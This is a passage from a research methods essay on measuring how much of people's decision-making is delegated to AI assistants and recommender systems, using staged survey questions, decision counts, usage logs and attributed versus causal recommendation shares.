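The simplest fix is to add "an AI system" to the list of possible deciders, next to the spouse and the relatives. That would work for a bill that an assistant pays without asking, but many assistants ask for approval before they spend money or send a message. A person who has just pressed "approve" can honestly answer "me", as Ana probably would.

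Approving an AI system's request is weak evidence that a person made a choice. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably safe and routine, so the figure doesn't show that users are careless. But when people approve nearly everything, researchers can't use their approvals to tell who is paying attention.

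Offering "the AI" as an answer could also cause the opposite mistake. Deciding involves several tasks that people can now split with software, so someone who chose the destination, dates and budget for a trip, and left only the payment to an AI assistant, might answer "the AI" because it made the booking.

### Dividing a decision into stages

Couples also split the work that goes into a decision. In *The Cognitive Dimension of Household Labor*, Daminger (2019) interviewed both members of 35 couples and separated the mental work of running a home into anticipating needs, identifying options, deciding, and monitoring the results. Men and women took part roughly equally in deciding, but women did more of the anticipating and monitoring.

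Behavioral Scientist's *How Couples Share “Cognitive Labor” and Why it Matters* describes a study in which participants wrote down every decision they made outside work over 24 hours, then talked through the entries. Fathers and mothers could both explain why they had picked a particular daycare centre. Only further questions revealed that, in nearly all cases, the woman had started the search and drawn up a shortlist before inviting her husband to visit the finalists. The couples were all college-educated parents of young children, so the study can't show how common this is among other couples. But it does show that asking about each stage of a decision can uncover work that the answer "we decided together" hides.

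A father who tours three centres on his wife's shortlist is in much the same position as Ana when she picks from her assistant's list. For decisions shared with software, five stages seem about right: noticing that a decision is due, finding options, ranking them, choosing one, and carrying out the choice. Ranking needs its own stage because an assistant can steer people by changing the order of a list. Carrying out the choice needs one too, because an assistant can place an order its user chose. Monitoring fits better among the follow-up questions, since a person can check a result no matter who or what produced it.

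### Specimen questions

The interviewer should name the decision, because people may forget the ones an assistant handled on its own. For example, the interviewer could say, "Think of the last time you booked a trip with at least one night away." Five questions follow.

1. *Noticing:* "Who or what first brought up that it was time to book?"
2. *Finding options:* "Who or what searched for places, transport and rooms?"
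3. *Ranking:* "Who or what cut the options down, or put them in order?"
4. *Choosing:* "Who or what picked the trip that you booked?"
5. *Carrying out:* "Who or what filled in the details and made the booking?"

The possible answers are "me", "someone I live with", "another person, such as a travel agent", "an AI assistant, app or website", "a mixture" (the interviewer notes who or what was involved), "this step didn't happen" and "don't know". The choosing question also offers "An AI system put forward one trip and I approved it", which lets people say they approved a trip without claiming to have compared options. The questions use "who or what" because "who" alone could lead people to name a person, though the wording is slightly clumsy.

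The interviewer then asks about four other things:

- *Wishes:* "Would you have preferred to do any of the other steps yourself?"
- *Changes:* "Before the booking went through, did you turn anything down, ask for other options or change a detail?"
- *Reversal:* "Could you have cancelled the next day, and what would it have cost?" Then: "Could you stop using the assistant for this whenever you liked?"
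- *Coping alone:* "If no AI system had been available that week, could you have arranged a trip you were happy with?" The answers run from "yes, easily" through "yes, but it would have taken much longer" and "only with another person's help" to "no". Then: "When did you last do that?"

A survey needs separate questions about whether a person can undo a decision and whether they can stop using the assistant, because either can be possible without the other. For example, a person may be unable to get a refund on a ticket but still be free to dismiss the assistant.

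The Control Preferences Scale, used in medicine, is a good model for the question about wishes. It offers patients five roles, from selecting the treatment themselves to leaving every decision to the doctor (*Shared Decision-Making and Role Preference Among Patients With Schizophrenia in Malaysia* gives the full wording). Researchers can use it to ask patients both who decided and who should decide, then subtract one answer from the other, as they did for *Patient participation in decisions about disease modifying anti-rheumatic drugs*.

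People may have more or less say in a decision than they want. In *Are elderly people with co-morbidities involved adequately in medical decision making*, 44 percent of 111 hospital patients had the role they wanted, 35 percent wanted a more active one, and 21 percent wanted a more passive one. The comparison left out 42 patients who said nobody had asked their opinion, so it may understate how many wanted more say. The scale's standard answers mention only the patient and the doctor, but researchers also used it in *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, a study of an AI tool for kidney transplant care.

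*Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) describes a more elaborate way to ask about changes, a scale by Hou and colleagues that divides people's reliance on AI during problem solving into reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative use. Hou and colleagues tested the scale on about 2,700 responses. But few people are likely to call their own behaviour thoughtless. People can more easily say whether they asked for a different flight, and a researcher can check the answer.

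Questions about whether people can make decisions without AI should measure ability separately from habit. In one item in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency* (2026), respondents say whether they turn to AI for support in decisions "even when I can make them myself with some effort". A person who never uses AI for decisions would disagree, but so might a person who can no longer make decisions without it.

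### Booking a holiday

Ana remembers that she has a week of leave to use up and asks her assistant to find a holiday somewhere warm for under £900. It searches several sites and shows her three packages, with Crete first and Lisbon third. She picks Lisbon, and the assistant enters her passport details and pays. If an interviewer asked who decided on the holiday, Ana would say "me", and she would be right. Asking her about each stage of the decision would also show that the assistant chose which three packages she saw and made the booking.

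| Stage | Ana's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Me | 1 |
| Finding options | An AI assistant | 0 |
| Ranking | An AI assistant | 0 |
| Choosing | Me | 1 |
| Carrying out | An AI assistant | 0 |

The score is the share of stages that the person did, with half a point for a shared stage:

score = (own stages + ½ × shared stages) / stages that happened

Ana did two of the five steps, or 40 percent. The formula leaves out steps that never happened, so a family that returns to the same cottage every year without looking elsewhere is not marked down for not searching. Approving a single proposal scores zero for choosing, even for people who read proposals carefully, because the score measures direct control and not the power to veto. The follow-up question about changes gives some sign of whether people use that veto.

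The stages are weighted equally for convenience, and different weights would change the scores. Ana would score 3/6, or 50 percent, if choosing counted double, and 2/6, or 33 percent, if ranking did. A man who noticed it was time to book and typed in his own card number, but whose assistant found and ranked the options and chose his trip, would score 40 percent like Ana, with much less say over where he went. Researchers should therefore publish the answers for each stage as well as the total.

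People with identical stage answers can be in quite different situations. Suppose Ana's colleague Marcus also noticed, let an assistant search and rank, chose from three packages, and let the assistant book.

| Follow-up | Ana | Marcus |
|---|---|---|
| Would have preferred to do more? | No | Yes, he wanted to see more hotels |
| Changed anything? | Asked for a later flight | No, he took the top package |
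| Could have cancelled? | Yes, free for two days | No, it was non-refundable |
| Could stop using the assistant? | Yes | Yes |
| Could have managed alone? | Yes, and did so last year | Doubts it, and last tried four years ago |

Ana seems to have delegated some chores. Marcus had less say than he wanted, couldn't undo the result, and may not be able to manage without the assistant. Adding these answers to the stage score would be a mistake, because the combination of answers matters more than any total. For example, a generous refund policy doesn't make up for being unable to plan a trip.

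Nobody would answer eleven questions about every decision they made in a week. Wheeler and colleagues asked each respondent about only one task per area of life, but still asked up to 22 questions about each of nine tasks, plus 14 background questions, in a survey designed to take about thirty minutes. That allows roughly eight or nine seconds per question. At the same pace, eleven questions would take about a minute and a half, though recalling a real event is slower than judging an imaginary one. In a household survey, there would probably be time for two or three decisions per person.

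### Surveys of how much AI involvement people want

Most existing surveys of delegation to AI concern what people want, or think a task needs, instead of what happened. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, built the best-known example, a Stanford database called WORKBank. Between January and May 2025, they collected ratings from 1,500 workers in 104 American occupations, covering 844 tasks that people do on computers. Fifty-two AI experts rated the same tasks. Everyone used a five-level Human Agency Scale:

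- H1: the AI agent does the whole task alone.
- H2: the agent needs a little human input to do its best work.
- H3: the person and the agent are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent can't complete the task without human input.
- H5: the agent can't function without continuous human involvement.

Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level isn't better in itself. H3 was the most common choice among workers in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts agreed on the level for 26.9 percent of tasks. Workers chose a higher level than the experts thought necessary in 47.5 percent of tasks, and a lower one in about a quarter. The experts put most of a travel agent's tasks at H1, meaning they thought software could already do them almost unaided.

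Shao and colleagues call the workers' ratings "desired" levels, but they asked "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" to do the task effectively. A worker who wants to stop doing expense reports but expects software to get them wrong might choose H4. A separate question about how much people wanted AI to do the task is better evidence of their wishes. Neither question shows who does the task now.

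Wheeler and colleagues' survey extends this approach from work to the rest of life. For tasks such as "Travel Booking", they mainly asked "how much of the task would you want it [the AI] to do", on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). Travel had the highest average of the nine areas, at 2.40, and mental health the lowest, at 1.51. Even for travel tasks, only 21 percent of answers were "the entire amount".

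The description of the booking task covers both finding and booking flights, hotels and transit, so a person who answers "a lot" could want the assistant to search but not choose, or to do everything except pay. Wheeler and colleagues found signs that people make such distinctions. Respondents who wanted AI to take the lead also wanted it to do more of the task, but the amount of collaboration they thought necessary had no clear link with how much they wanted to hand over. Wheeler and colleagues therefore recommend measuring separately how much of the work AI does, how involved the person stays, who leads, and who has authority over important steps. Stage questions partly do this. One survey question covered actual behaviour, asking whether people had ever used AI for the task, but a "yes" could mean a single search or years of regular use.

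*You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) is another study of preferences, in which software developers described how much autonomy they would grant AI. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) is closer to what a survey of agency needs, because its 20 student participants rated an AI agent on tasks it had carried out. Some called a result successful but regretted that the agent had acted without authorisation, which the study calls "delegation regret". A question about satisfaction with the result would not have revealed this regret, but the follow-up question about wishes should.

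Questions about who people want to make a decision and who actually makes it are most useful when the same people answer both. If 60 percent of people want to choose their own hotels and 60 percent do choose them, everyone might have the arrangement they want, or as many as 80 percent might not, and only comparing each person's two answers can show which is true.

### Testing the questions

Nobody has tested this module, and a few of its questions will almost certainly confuse people. Cognitive interviews are the cheapest way to find out which ones. Burchardt and colleagues held 34 for the British template. Interviewers should listen for whether people count a website's "recommended" order as ranking, whether they count a reminder email as noticing, and whether someone who told an assistant to "book it" thinks they carried out the booking. The main expense of about thirty interviews is the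 time needed to conduct and analyse them. These interviews can show that people understand a question, but not that their answers are true.

A second informant, such as a partner, can partly check the facts. Questions about the stages of a decision should work fairly well for this, since couples in the Philippines agreed more often about how a decision happened than about who made it. Questioning the partner separately roughly doubles the cost of interviewing, and this check doesn't work for people who live alone. Partners also can't see much of the work that goes into a decision. One may know that a holiday was booked but not whether the other spent an evening comparing hotels or ten seconds approving one.

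Usage logs are a stronger check, but most people won't hand them over. In *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026), 139 of 932 people qualified and 52 completed the study. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), 767 of 2,884 eligible people donated their ChatGPT histories, and 425 of those donors, about 15 percent of everyone eligible, later supplied a second record. The 300 donors in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) obtained their histories through their right of access under European data protection law. People who go to this trouble may not be typical. To reduce the loss of privacy, Cheng and colleagues had software label the messages, and they received the labels and timestamps but no conversations. The software still sent the text to Google's Gemini for labelling.

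Participants underestimated how often they asked AI for judgements and decisions, and the analysis of their own messages often surprised them, which suggests that such checks are worth the effort. Cheng and colleagues could also tell some stages of a decision apart. Someone who writes "Make a plan for what I should do this evening" hands over the choice, while someone who asks for several ways to spend the evening hands over only the search. Over time, the same people asked AI relatively more often to choose and less often to search.

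Sehgal and colleagues found a large gap between reported and recorded AI use on Prolific, a platform where people take part in paid research. When asked directly, 11 percent of workers said they had ever used AI to help complete a study. In a different group of 408 weekly ChatGPT users, donated chat histories showed that 68 percent had done so. The groups aren't strictly comparable, but about 63 percent of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT weekly. If those workers resembled the donors, at least 43 percent of everyone surveyed (0.63 × 0.68) should have said yes.

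Shame doesn't seem to explain much of this, because an indirect method that concealed each person's answer raised the figure only to 14 percent. Forgetting is a more plausible explanation, because AI helped with just 1 percent of the donors' submissions. Forgetting should affect a question about last month's holiday less than one about anything a person has ever done.

Logs can be incomplete too. About three-quarters of Sehgal and colleagues' donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers didn't collect those histories. Logs also can't show how somebody felt about what happened, a limitation that *Studying Behavioral Addiction by Combining Surveys and Digital Traces* (2025) discusses for TikTok. It is therefore sensible to check the stage answers against logs but rely on respondents for what they wished. Companies can compare answers with logs much more cheaply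 than outside researchers can. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) linked some users' answers to an 11-question pop-up survey with records of their usage.

Researchers could also try to calculate the person's share of the work from logs alone. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an "Offloading Score" by Padmakumar and colleagues that estimates how much mental effort a person handed to AI by reconstructing how the work would have gone without it. So far, the score has been validated only with 40 developers doing programming tasks, where software records most of the steps. It would be much harder to reconstruct how Ana would have chosen a holiday without AI.

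Researchers can plant errors to test whether people who say they check proposals really do. With participants' consent, a test assistant could make ten proposals, two of them plainly wrong, such as a hotel booking for the wrong month. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) lists measures that suit this design, including how often people agree with the AI, over-reliance (accepting bad advice) and under-reliance (rejecting good advice). Someone who approves all ten proposals accepts both errors, and someone who rejects all ten loses eight good proposals. A careful person approves only the eight good ones. The agreement rate alone can mislead, because a careless person who approved both errors and rejected two good proposals would also have approved eight.

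This test takes the most work because researchers have to build the assistant, stop the bad bookings before anyone is charged, and explain the deception afterwards. People who expect errors will also check more carefully than usual, and the test has to last long enough for attention to fade. Hyrax reports that in a trial by Anthropic, people blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after fifty or more requests.

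Respondents can also use AI systems to answer the survey. AI-assisted answers were rare on Prolific, but about half of the affected submissions involved ratings, multiple-choice questions or other fixed formats. Just 5 percent of workers produced 64 percent of the affected submissions. A few such people hardly matter for most research, but they may be among the most interesting respondents in a survey about delegation, where an AI system would be describing how much they rely on it. Interviewing some of the sample in person would help show whether this distorts the results.

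### Which of the five test people the module identifies

The willing delegator's assistant notices each bill, compares the tariffs, chooses one and pays, so she scores close to zero. This is harmless because, according to her other answers, she wanted the arrangement, overruled the assistant in March, could end the arrangement tomorrow, and could do the job herself. Researchers using the module can correctly identify her as someone who has delegated, provided they don't read a low score as a loss.

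It also works well for the nominal decider. She can truthfully say that the assistant proposed a single insurance renewal and that she approved it without changes. One such answer means little, but the same answers about three randomly selected decisions would be a good reason to give her the test with planted errors.

The dependent delegator has the same stage score as the willing delegator and is just as happy with the arrangement. If he said he could manage alone but also said he last paid the bills himself three years ago, a researcher should doubt his confidence. Only a test of his unaided skill could confirm that doubt.

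The steered chooser would score three out of five for his shopping, since he notices what he needs, chooses a product and places the order. If he realises that the shopping assistant finds and ranks the products, his answers show where somebody could be steering him. But they can't show that commissions determine the ranking, and he would say he is happy to leave it to software.

The excluded person would get a perfect score on the first five questions because she noticed that her lease was ending, searched for flats, compared them, picked one and sent the application, all without AI. Somebody else's software then rejected her application. For jobs, loans, flats and anything else people apply for, the interviewer needs a sixth question: "Who or what decided whether you got it?" She might answer "the letting agent" or "don't know", so the researcher would then have to ask the agent how the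 decision was made.

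## Counting the decisions people make themselves

A household survey has time to ask about two or three decisions, but most people make far more in a day. To describe a whole week, a researcher has to count decisions and work out what proportion the person made themselves, which requires defining what counts as one decision. Making a sandwich could count as a single decision or as separate decisions about whether to eat, which bread to use, what to put on it and where to sit.

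### Two hundred food decisions a day

The best-known count of everyday decisions comes from *Mindless Eating* (Wansink and Sobal, 2007), which reported that people make over 200 decisions a day about eating and drinking, most of them without noticing. Wansink and Sobal first asked people to estimate their daily total, then asked how many decisions they made about when, what, how much, where and with whom to eat at a typical meal. They multiplied the answers to the second question by the number of meals, snacks and drinks in a typical day. According to the Max Planck Society's *The myth of 200 daily food decisions* (2025), the 154 participants gave an average overall estimate of 14.4, but their detailed answers came to 226.7. Wansink and Sobal took the difference, 212.3, as the number of "mindless" decisions.

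Because the answers are multiplied, small differences in them change the total a lot. Suppose a woman eats or drinks 12 times a day. Her total is 60 if she reports one decision of each of the five kinds every time, and 240 if she reports four of each.

In *The (mis-)measurement of food decisions* (2025), Maria Almudena Claassen, Jutta Mata and Ralph Hertwig criticise the figure and attribute the gap to the subadditivity effect, people's tendency to give a higher total when they estimate the parts of something separately. In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Beyond the 200 Food Decisions Myth*, Claassen asks her interviewer both questions. The interviewer first estimates about 15 decisions a day. Asked for details, she starts to wonder whether each of ten or more ingredients in one dish counts. She had presumably noticed choosing the vegetables, but hadn't thought of each one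 as a decision.

Cornell University found that Wansink had committed academic misconduct, and 18 of his articles were retracted. This article was not among them, and Claassen and her colleagues object to its method but don't allege fraud. Claassen says nobody has tried to replicate the result, though other academic work has cited it almost 500 times. *Healthy food choices are happy food choices*, for example, repeats the figure as a fact.

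The critique doesn't show that 14.4 is the right number either. Without a definition of a decision, any total is arbitrary, and so is the share that people make themselves. Suppose Ana tells her assistant to plan a salmon dinner for Friday, and it picks the recipe, the side dish, the shop and six brands of ingredient. She made 100 percent of the decisions if dinner counts as one, but only 10 percent if each choice counts separately.

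Claassen recommends that researchers specify four things before they count: the setting, the unit, the period and whose decision it is. A study might cover weekday dinners at home, count only the choice of main dish, last four weeks, and follow either the person who eats the food or the one who buys it. Researchers who study AI assistants also need to use the same unit for people and software. Otherwise they could compare a log of every step an assistant took with a person's rough memory of "choosing dinner".

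### Diaries, phone prompts and logs

The simplest method is a diary in which people write down their decisions as they go or at the end of the day. Diaries can cover every area of life and can include decisions that leave no other record, such as deciding not to ring a friend. But people forget small choices by the evening, and they can't write down a decision if they don't know their assistant made it.

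Phone prompts reduce forgetting. *Examining the Longitudinal Impact of Within- and Between-Day Fluctuations*, a study of how parents feed young children, used two kinds of prompt. Parents filled in a form after each meal or snack with their child (median 2.8 minutes) and answered text messages that arrived at random times (median 1.2 minutes). *A Smartphone App Combining Global Positioning System Data and Ecological Momentary Assessment* describes an app that asks whether a food purchase was planned or spontaneous, and whom it was for. Researchers could easily add a question about who or what suggested the purchase.

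Frequent prompts are tiring. *A descriptive assessment of a broad range of food-related parenting practices* found that parents reported an average of 2.7 eating occasions a day, and that only 84 of the 116 parents supplied ten or more days of reports. At 2.8 minutes per report, this would take seven or eight minutes a day for food alone. Prompts also tend to miss large decisions, because these are rare. An eight-day study has only about a 2 percent chance (8/365) of catching a decision that someone makes once a year.

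In time-use surveys, people report what they did during a day and for how long. National statistics offices have run these surveys for years, so the results can provide a baseline from before AI assistants. Wheeler and colleagues used the categories of the American Time Use Survey to check that their nine areas covered most of everyday life. But these surveys record activities rather than decisions, and half an hour of "grocery shopping" could involve one decision or forty. If an assistant takes over the shopping, the half hour disappears from the survey, which doesn't show whether the person still chooses the groceries.

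Device logs, collected with consent, are the best record of what an assistant did when its user wasn't paying attention. They don't record what happens away from the device, and most people decline to share them. Receipts show what a household bought but not who chose it. A good study would probably use logs for the assistant's decisions, a week of prompts for the person's small decisions, and an interview about large decisions over the past year.

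### Weighting decisions by their stakes

The self-decision share is the proportion of a person's decisions that the person makes. Since choosing a surgeon matters more than choosing a soap, researchers can give each decision a weight:

self-decision share = weight of the decisions the person made / weight of all the decisions

Suppose someone faces 95 small decisions with a weight of 1 each and five large ones with a weight of 20 each. The total weight is 95 + (5 × 20) = 195.

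| | Share by count | Share by weight |
|---|---|---|
| Hands over 60 small decisions | 40/100 = 40% | 135/195 = 69% |
| Hands over 3 large decisions | 97/100 = 97% | 135/195 = 69% |

A simple count makes someone who lets software make many small decisions look much less in charge than someone who lets it make a few large ones, such as choosing a job, a mortgage and a medical treatment. Weighting decisions by importance corrects this, but it can give these two very different people the same score. It is therefore better to publish the shares of small and large decisions that people make themselves alongside the total.

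The results also depend on the weights. If each large decision had a weight of 50 instead of 20, the total would be 345, and the shares would be 83 percent for the person who handed over small decisions and 57 percent for the other. The data don't show which weight is right.

Researchers can at least make their judgements of stakes consistent. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, used an AI classifier to sort tasks into four tiers (ephemeral, operational, consequential and high-stakes) based on whether a task could be undone, who else would see the result, and how much financial, legal or safety impact it could have. These criteria leave out how much the person cares. A couple may care far more about their wedding menu than about their pension, even though the menu is easy to change until the week before and has little legal or financial impact.

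The team numbered the tiers from 0 to 3 to compare kinds of task. Legal and financial guidance averaged 2.14, and coursework averaged 1.06. The numbers rank the tiers but would make poor weights, because ephemeral decisions would count for nothing and a high-stakes decision would count only as much as three operational ones.

### What people now hand over to AI

The existing measure closest to a self-decision share comes from Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the user or Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

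The user's combined share would depend on how many decisions of each kind there were. Suppose a session has five planning decisions and 20 execution decisions. At the average rates of 70 percent for planning and 20 percent for execution, the user makes 3.5 + 4 = 7.5 of the 25 decisions, or 30 percent. If each planning decision counts as much as four execution decisions, the user's share is 18/40, or 45 percent. The classifier also had to judge which decisions were "meaningful", so the problem with food decisions applies here too.

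Making fewer decisions doesn't seem to be a sign of weakness in this setting. Each prompt from a user Claude rated an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in verified success. Claude judged expertise partly by how precise the instructions were, and precise instructions may themselves let an agent do more before it has to check in. Still, a person's low share of execution decisions shouldn't be read as lost agency.

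Most people use chatbots for things other than code. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 OpenAI study of ChatGPT in which more than 70 percent of conversations were unrelated to work. The main uses were practical guidance, information and help with writing. According to Anthropic's June 2026 Economic Index report, personal use of Claude's chat and Cowork products rises from around 35 percent of conversations on weekdays to just under half at weekends. Twenty-two percent of personal conversations produced a recommendation. These figures don't measure how many decisions people handed over, because someone can ask for a recommendation and ignore it.

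Shao and colleagues looked more closely at who was in charge in 249,834 conversations from the Claude.ai website in April and May 2026. The person led in 72 percent of them. AI did the work mostly or entirely by itself in 18 percent. That share was 59 percent for making presentations but only 5 percent for personal medical guidance. Among conversations with a task to assess, 44 percent were consequential and 12 percent high-stakes. People used Claude's output without changes in 21 percent of ephemeral tasks and 13 percent of high-stakes ones.

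These results suggest that most people who bring important matters to a chatbot remain involved. But the results describe conversations, and one conversation can contain many decisions. They also leave out the decisions people make without AI, so they can't show what share of anyone's important decisions involves Claude. The sample excluded Claude Code and Cowork, the products in which people delegate most.

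In the June report, the median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article involved 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that did so had one human prompt. People who move from chatbots to agents may therefore hand over more of the same task. But in an earlier report in the series, Anthropic (2026) found that collaborative use had increased slightly by February 2026.

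The wording of a question can also affect a classifier's answers, much as it affected people's answers about food. Anthropic (2026), describing the programme that gave Shao and colleagues their data, says a poorly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories. Such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. Shao and colleagues tested each question on ten public conversations, revising it until the classifier matched their own labels every time. Even perfect agreement on so few examples is weak evidence that the classifier is accurate.

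Survey data on shopping and errands are much sparser, and they mostly count people instead of decisions. Chain Store Age reports on two consumer surveys by Radial, a logistics company with an interest in online shopping. Fifty-eight percent of people were open to placing orders through an AI assistant, but only 6 percent had done so, and 53 percent would want to approve every purchase first. In a YouGov survey taken soon after Walmart launched its shopping assistant, 14 percent had used a shopping assistant of any kind, even if only to read a summary of reviews. About a quarter of American adults used chatbots daily in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

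AI agents were probably making very few purchases for most people when these surveys took place. A national average of the self-decision share would have stayed close to 100 percent, even if a small group had handed over nearly all their decisions. Researchers should therefore report both the average and the number of people with a low share.

### When the number of decisions changes

AI removes some decisions from people's lives and creates others. *Assistant or Actor?* points out that people who use agents have to decide what to delegate, how much autonomy to grant and when to step in. Suppose Ana used to make 100 decisions a week. She now hands 40 of them to her assistant and makes 15 new ones about how to use it. If the researcher ignores the new decisions, Ana makes 60 out of 100 herself, or 60 percent. If the researcher includes them, she makes 75 out of 115, or 65 percent. If the researcher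 treats the 40 as chores that no longer need deciding, she makes 100 percent of her decisions herself.

Software can also make a decision much more often than a person would. Suppose a man makes 365 decisions a year about money, one of which is his choice of energy tariff. He hands that one to an AI assistant that compares tariffs every day. The assistant now makes 365 decisions a year and he makes 364, so his share falls from 100 percent to about 50 percent because he gave up one yearly decision.

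Researchers could avoid this problem by using a fixed list, much as statisticians measure inflation by tracking the price of a standard basket of goods. They could track who made the latest decision about each of 50 named matters, such as the energy tariff, the family doctor and the last holiday. Each matter would count once, however often software reconsidered it. Researchers would have to update the list occasionally and separately record new kinds of decisions, such as what an assistant may do without asking.

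Even a perfect count of someone's decisions wouldn't show how free they are, because people often arrange their lives to avoid making them. A tenant with an irregular income may decide every week which bill to pay first, while her neighbour, on a steady salary, pays by direct debit. The tenant makes more decisions because she has less money, and few people would call her freer.

Many AI users hope for something like the neighbour's position. Anthropic asked about 9,700 Claude users what they hoped an economy shaped by AI would look like in ten years, and just over half mentioned automating tedious work to free up time. The respondents were fairly regular users, not a cross-section of the public. Whether they get what they hope for depends partly on who controls the time saved. If Ana gives up 40 small decisions and paints for three more hours a week, she has probably gained freedom. If her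 employer fills those hours with extra work, she may have gained nothing. Researchers could distinguish these outcomes with a time-use diary, but not by counting decisions alone.

### The five test people's shares

Both delegators would have a share close to zero for household bills, although only one of them could manage without the assistant. Weighting the decisions wouldn't tell the two apart, because they have handed over the same ones.

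As with Ana's approvals, the share of decisions credited to the person who nominally decides could be 100 percent or close to zero, depending on the counting rule. Reporting separate shares for small and large decisions would at least make the insurance renewal easier to notice.

The steered chooser would score 100 percent for shopping under almost any rule, because he picks every product himself. To lower his score, a researcher would have to count the choice of which three products to show him as a separate decision and know that somebody else made it.

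The excluded person would also score 100 percent if the researcher counted only decisions made within her household. If the count also includes decisions that other people or software make about her, her share for housing is 50 percent, because she decided to apply for 20 flats and software rejected her 20 times. If each letting decision has five times the weight of an application, her share falls to 20/120, or 17 percent. This describes her situation better, but rejections by human letting agents would lower her share just as much, so the researcher would also have to record whether a person or software made each decision.

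## The share of media and purchases that comes from recommendations

In a count of decisions, every film a viewer picks counts as her decision, even if a streaming service arranged the screen she picked it from. Companies have sometimes published the share of viewing or sales that follows a recommendation, which takes this arranging into account. The best-known figures are 80 percent for Netflix, 70 percent for YouTube and 35 percent for Amazon.

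### Where the well-known figures come from

The Amazon figure has the weakest support. *How retailers can keep up with consumers* (MacKenzie, Meyer and Noble, 2013), an article for the consultancy McKinsey, states that recommendations account for 35 percent of what people buy on Amazon and 75 percent of what they watch on Netflix, but gives no source for either number. The Amazon figure had circulated since at least December 2006, when Greg Linden, who had worked on Amazon's recommendations, quoted it on his blog from an article about a start-up. That article attributed the figure to Amazon.

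Amazon may have counted only purchases made straight after a click on a recommendation, or all purchases of products that the customer had seen recommended. Linden recalled that personalisation produced "well more than 20% of sales" when he left in 2002, according to the blog Purple Motes, which calls the 35 percent figure unsourced. His recollection makes 35 percent more believable but doesn't show how it was calculated. University of Florida professor Anuj Kumar calls McKinsey's numbers "hard to believe" in the university's *How helpful are product recommendations, really?* (2018).

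Netflix's figure has changed along with its business. In January 2006, when the company rented out DVDs, the New York Times reported that the site had recommended roughly two-thirds of the films people rented. The newspaper added that customers might never have considered these films otherwise (quoted in Linden, 2006, *The value of recommendations*). The two-thirds figure can't show whether that is true, because someone might rent a film that both the site and her sister had recommended.

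The best-documented figure comes from Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, who worked at Netflix. In *The Netflix Recommender System* (2015), they wrote that the company's recommender influenced the choice of about 80 percent of hours streamed, and that search accounted for the other 20 percent. With only two categories, anything a person doesn't search for counts as recommended. That seems to include unfinished series, because they list the "Continue Watching" row as part of the recommender. Suppose Ana watches ten hours in a month. She finds two by searching, spends three on later episodes of a series her brother told her about, and picks five from rows of suggestions. Her recommended share is 80 percent if the series counts as recommended, and 50 percent if it doesn't.

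*The YouTube video recommendation system* (Davidson, Liebald and colleagues, 2010) reported that recommendations produced about 60 percent of video clicks from the home page, as Linden noted at the time. This figure leaves out people who arrived through a search or a link. In January 2018, YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, said recommendations accounted for 70 percent of all watch time, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Says 70% Of All Watch Time Is Driven By Its Own Recommendations* (2018).

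Other outlets reported the same remarks differently. CBS News reported "more than 75 percent" of viewing time, a figure that CNET corrected to more than 70 percent within hours. Cheddar reported 70 percent of views instead of time, and the two can differ widely. If someone searches for a one-hour lecture and then watches nine recommended two-minute clips, recommendations account for 90 percent of her views but only 23 percent of her viewing time (18 of 78 minutes). In an undated account of the system, YouTube says only that recommendations drive more viewing than subscriptions or search.

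The share that comes from recommendations is less informative for newer products. In a short-video feed that plays one clip after another, the platform picks nearly everything, so the share is close to 100 percent by design. The same is true of purchases from an AI shopping assistant's shortlist, though surveys have found few people buying this way. Tubefilter's *More AI* reports that YouTube has tested a feed that users shape by typing a prompt. A user who asks for slow documentaries about rivers and watches the first one has partly searched and partly accepted a recommendation.

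### Attributed share and causal share

All of these figures are attributed shares, meaning the proportion of items that people reached through a recommendation. The causal share is the proportion they would not have chosen without the recommendation.

Suppose a man watches 100 films in a year and picks 80 of them from recommendations. He would have watched 60 of those 80 anyway, because he had read the reviews or liked the director.

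attributed share = 80/100 = 80%

causal share = (80 − 60)/100 = 20%

The attributed share is usually the larger of the two, but it can miss some of the influence of recommendations. If a viewer notices a recommended film on the home page on Monday and searches for it on Friday, the viewing is logged as coming from search.

Neither share shows whether recommendations made him watch more. Without recommendations, he might have replaced the 20 films with 20 others, or spent those evenings reading. His total viewing would stay the same in the first case and fall by 20 percent in the second, though the causal share is 20 percent in both. Companies care mostly about total viewing, but anyone studying his agency would also want to know when recommendations led him to watch one film instead of another.

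### Estimating what people would have done anyway

In *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data*, Sharma, Hofman and Watts (2015) estimated the share of Amazon page visits caused by recommendations, without running an experiment on the site. They used browsing records from September 2013 to May 2014 for 2.1 million people who had installed Microsoft's Bing Toolbar and agreed to share their history. A code in each Amazon web address showed whether the person had searched for the product or clicked on a recommendation. Clicks on recommendations accounted for about 30 percent of visits to product pages, and for more than half of visits to pages for shoes and clothes.

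Many of those visits would have happened anyway. Someone shopping for winter gloves may click on a recommended hat when she was already planning to search for one. Sharma, Hofman and Watts call this a convenience click.

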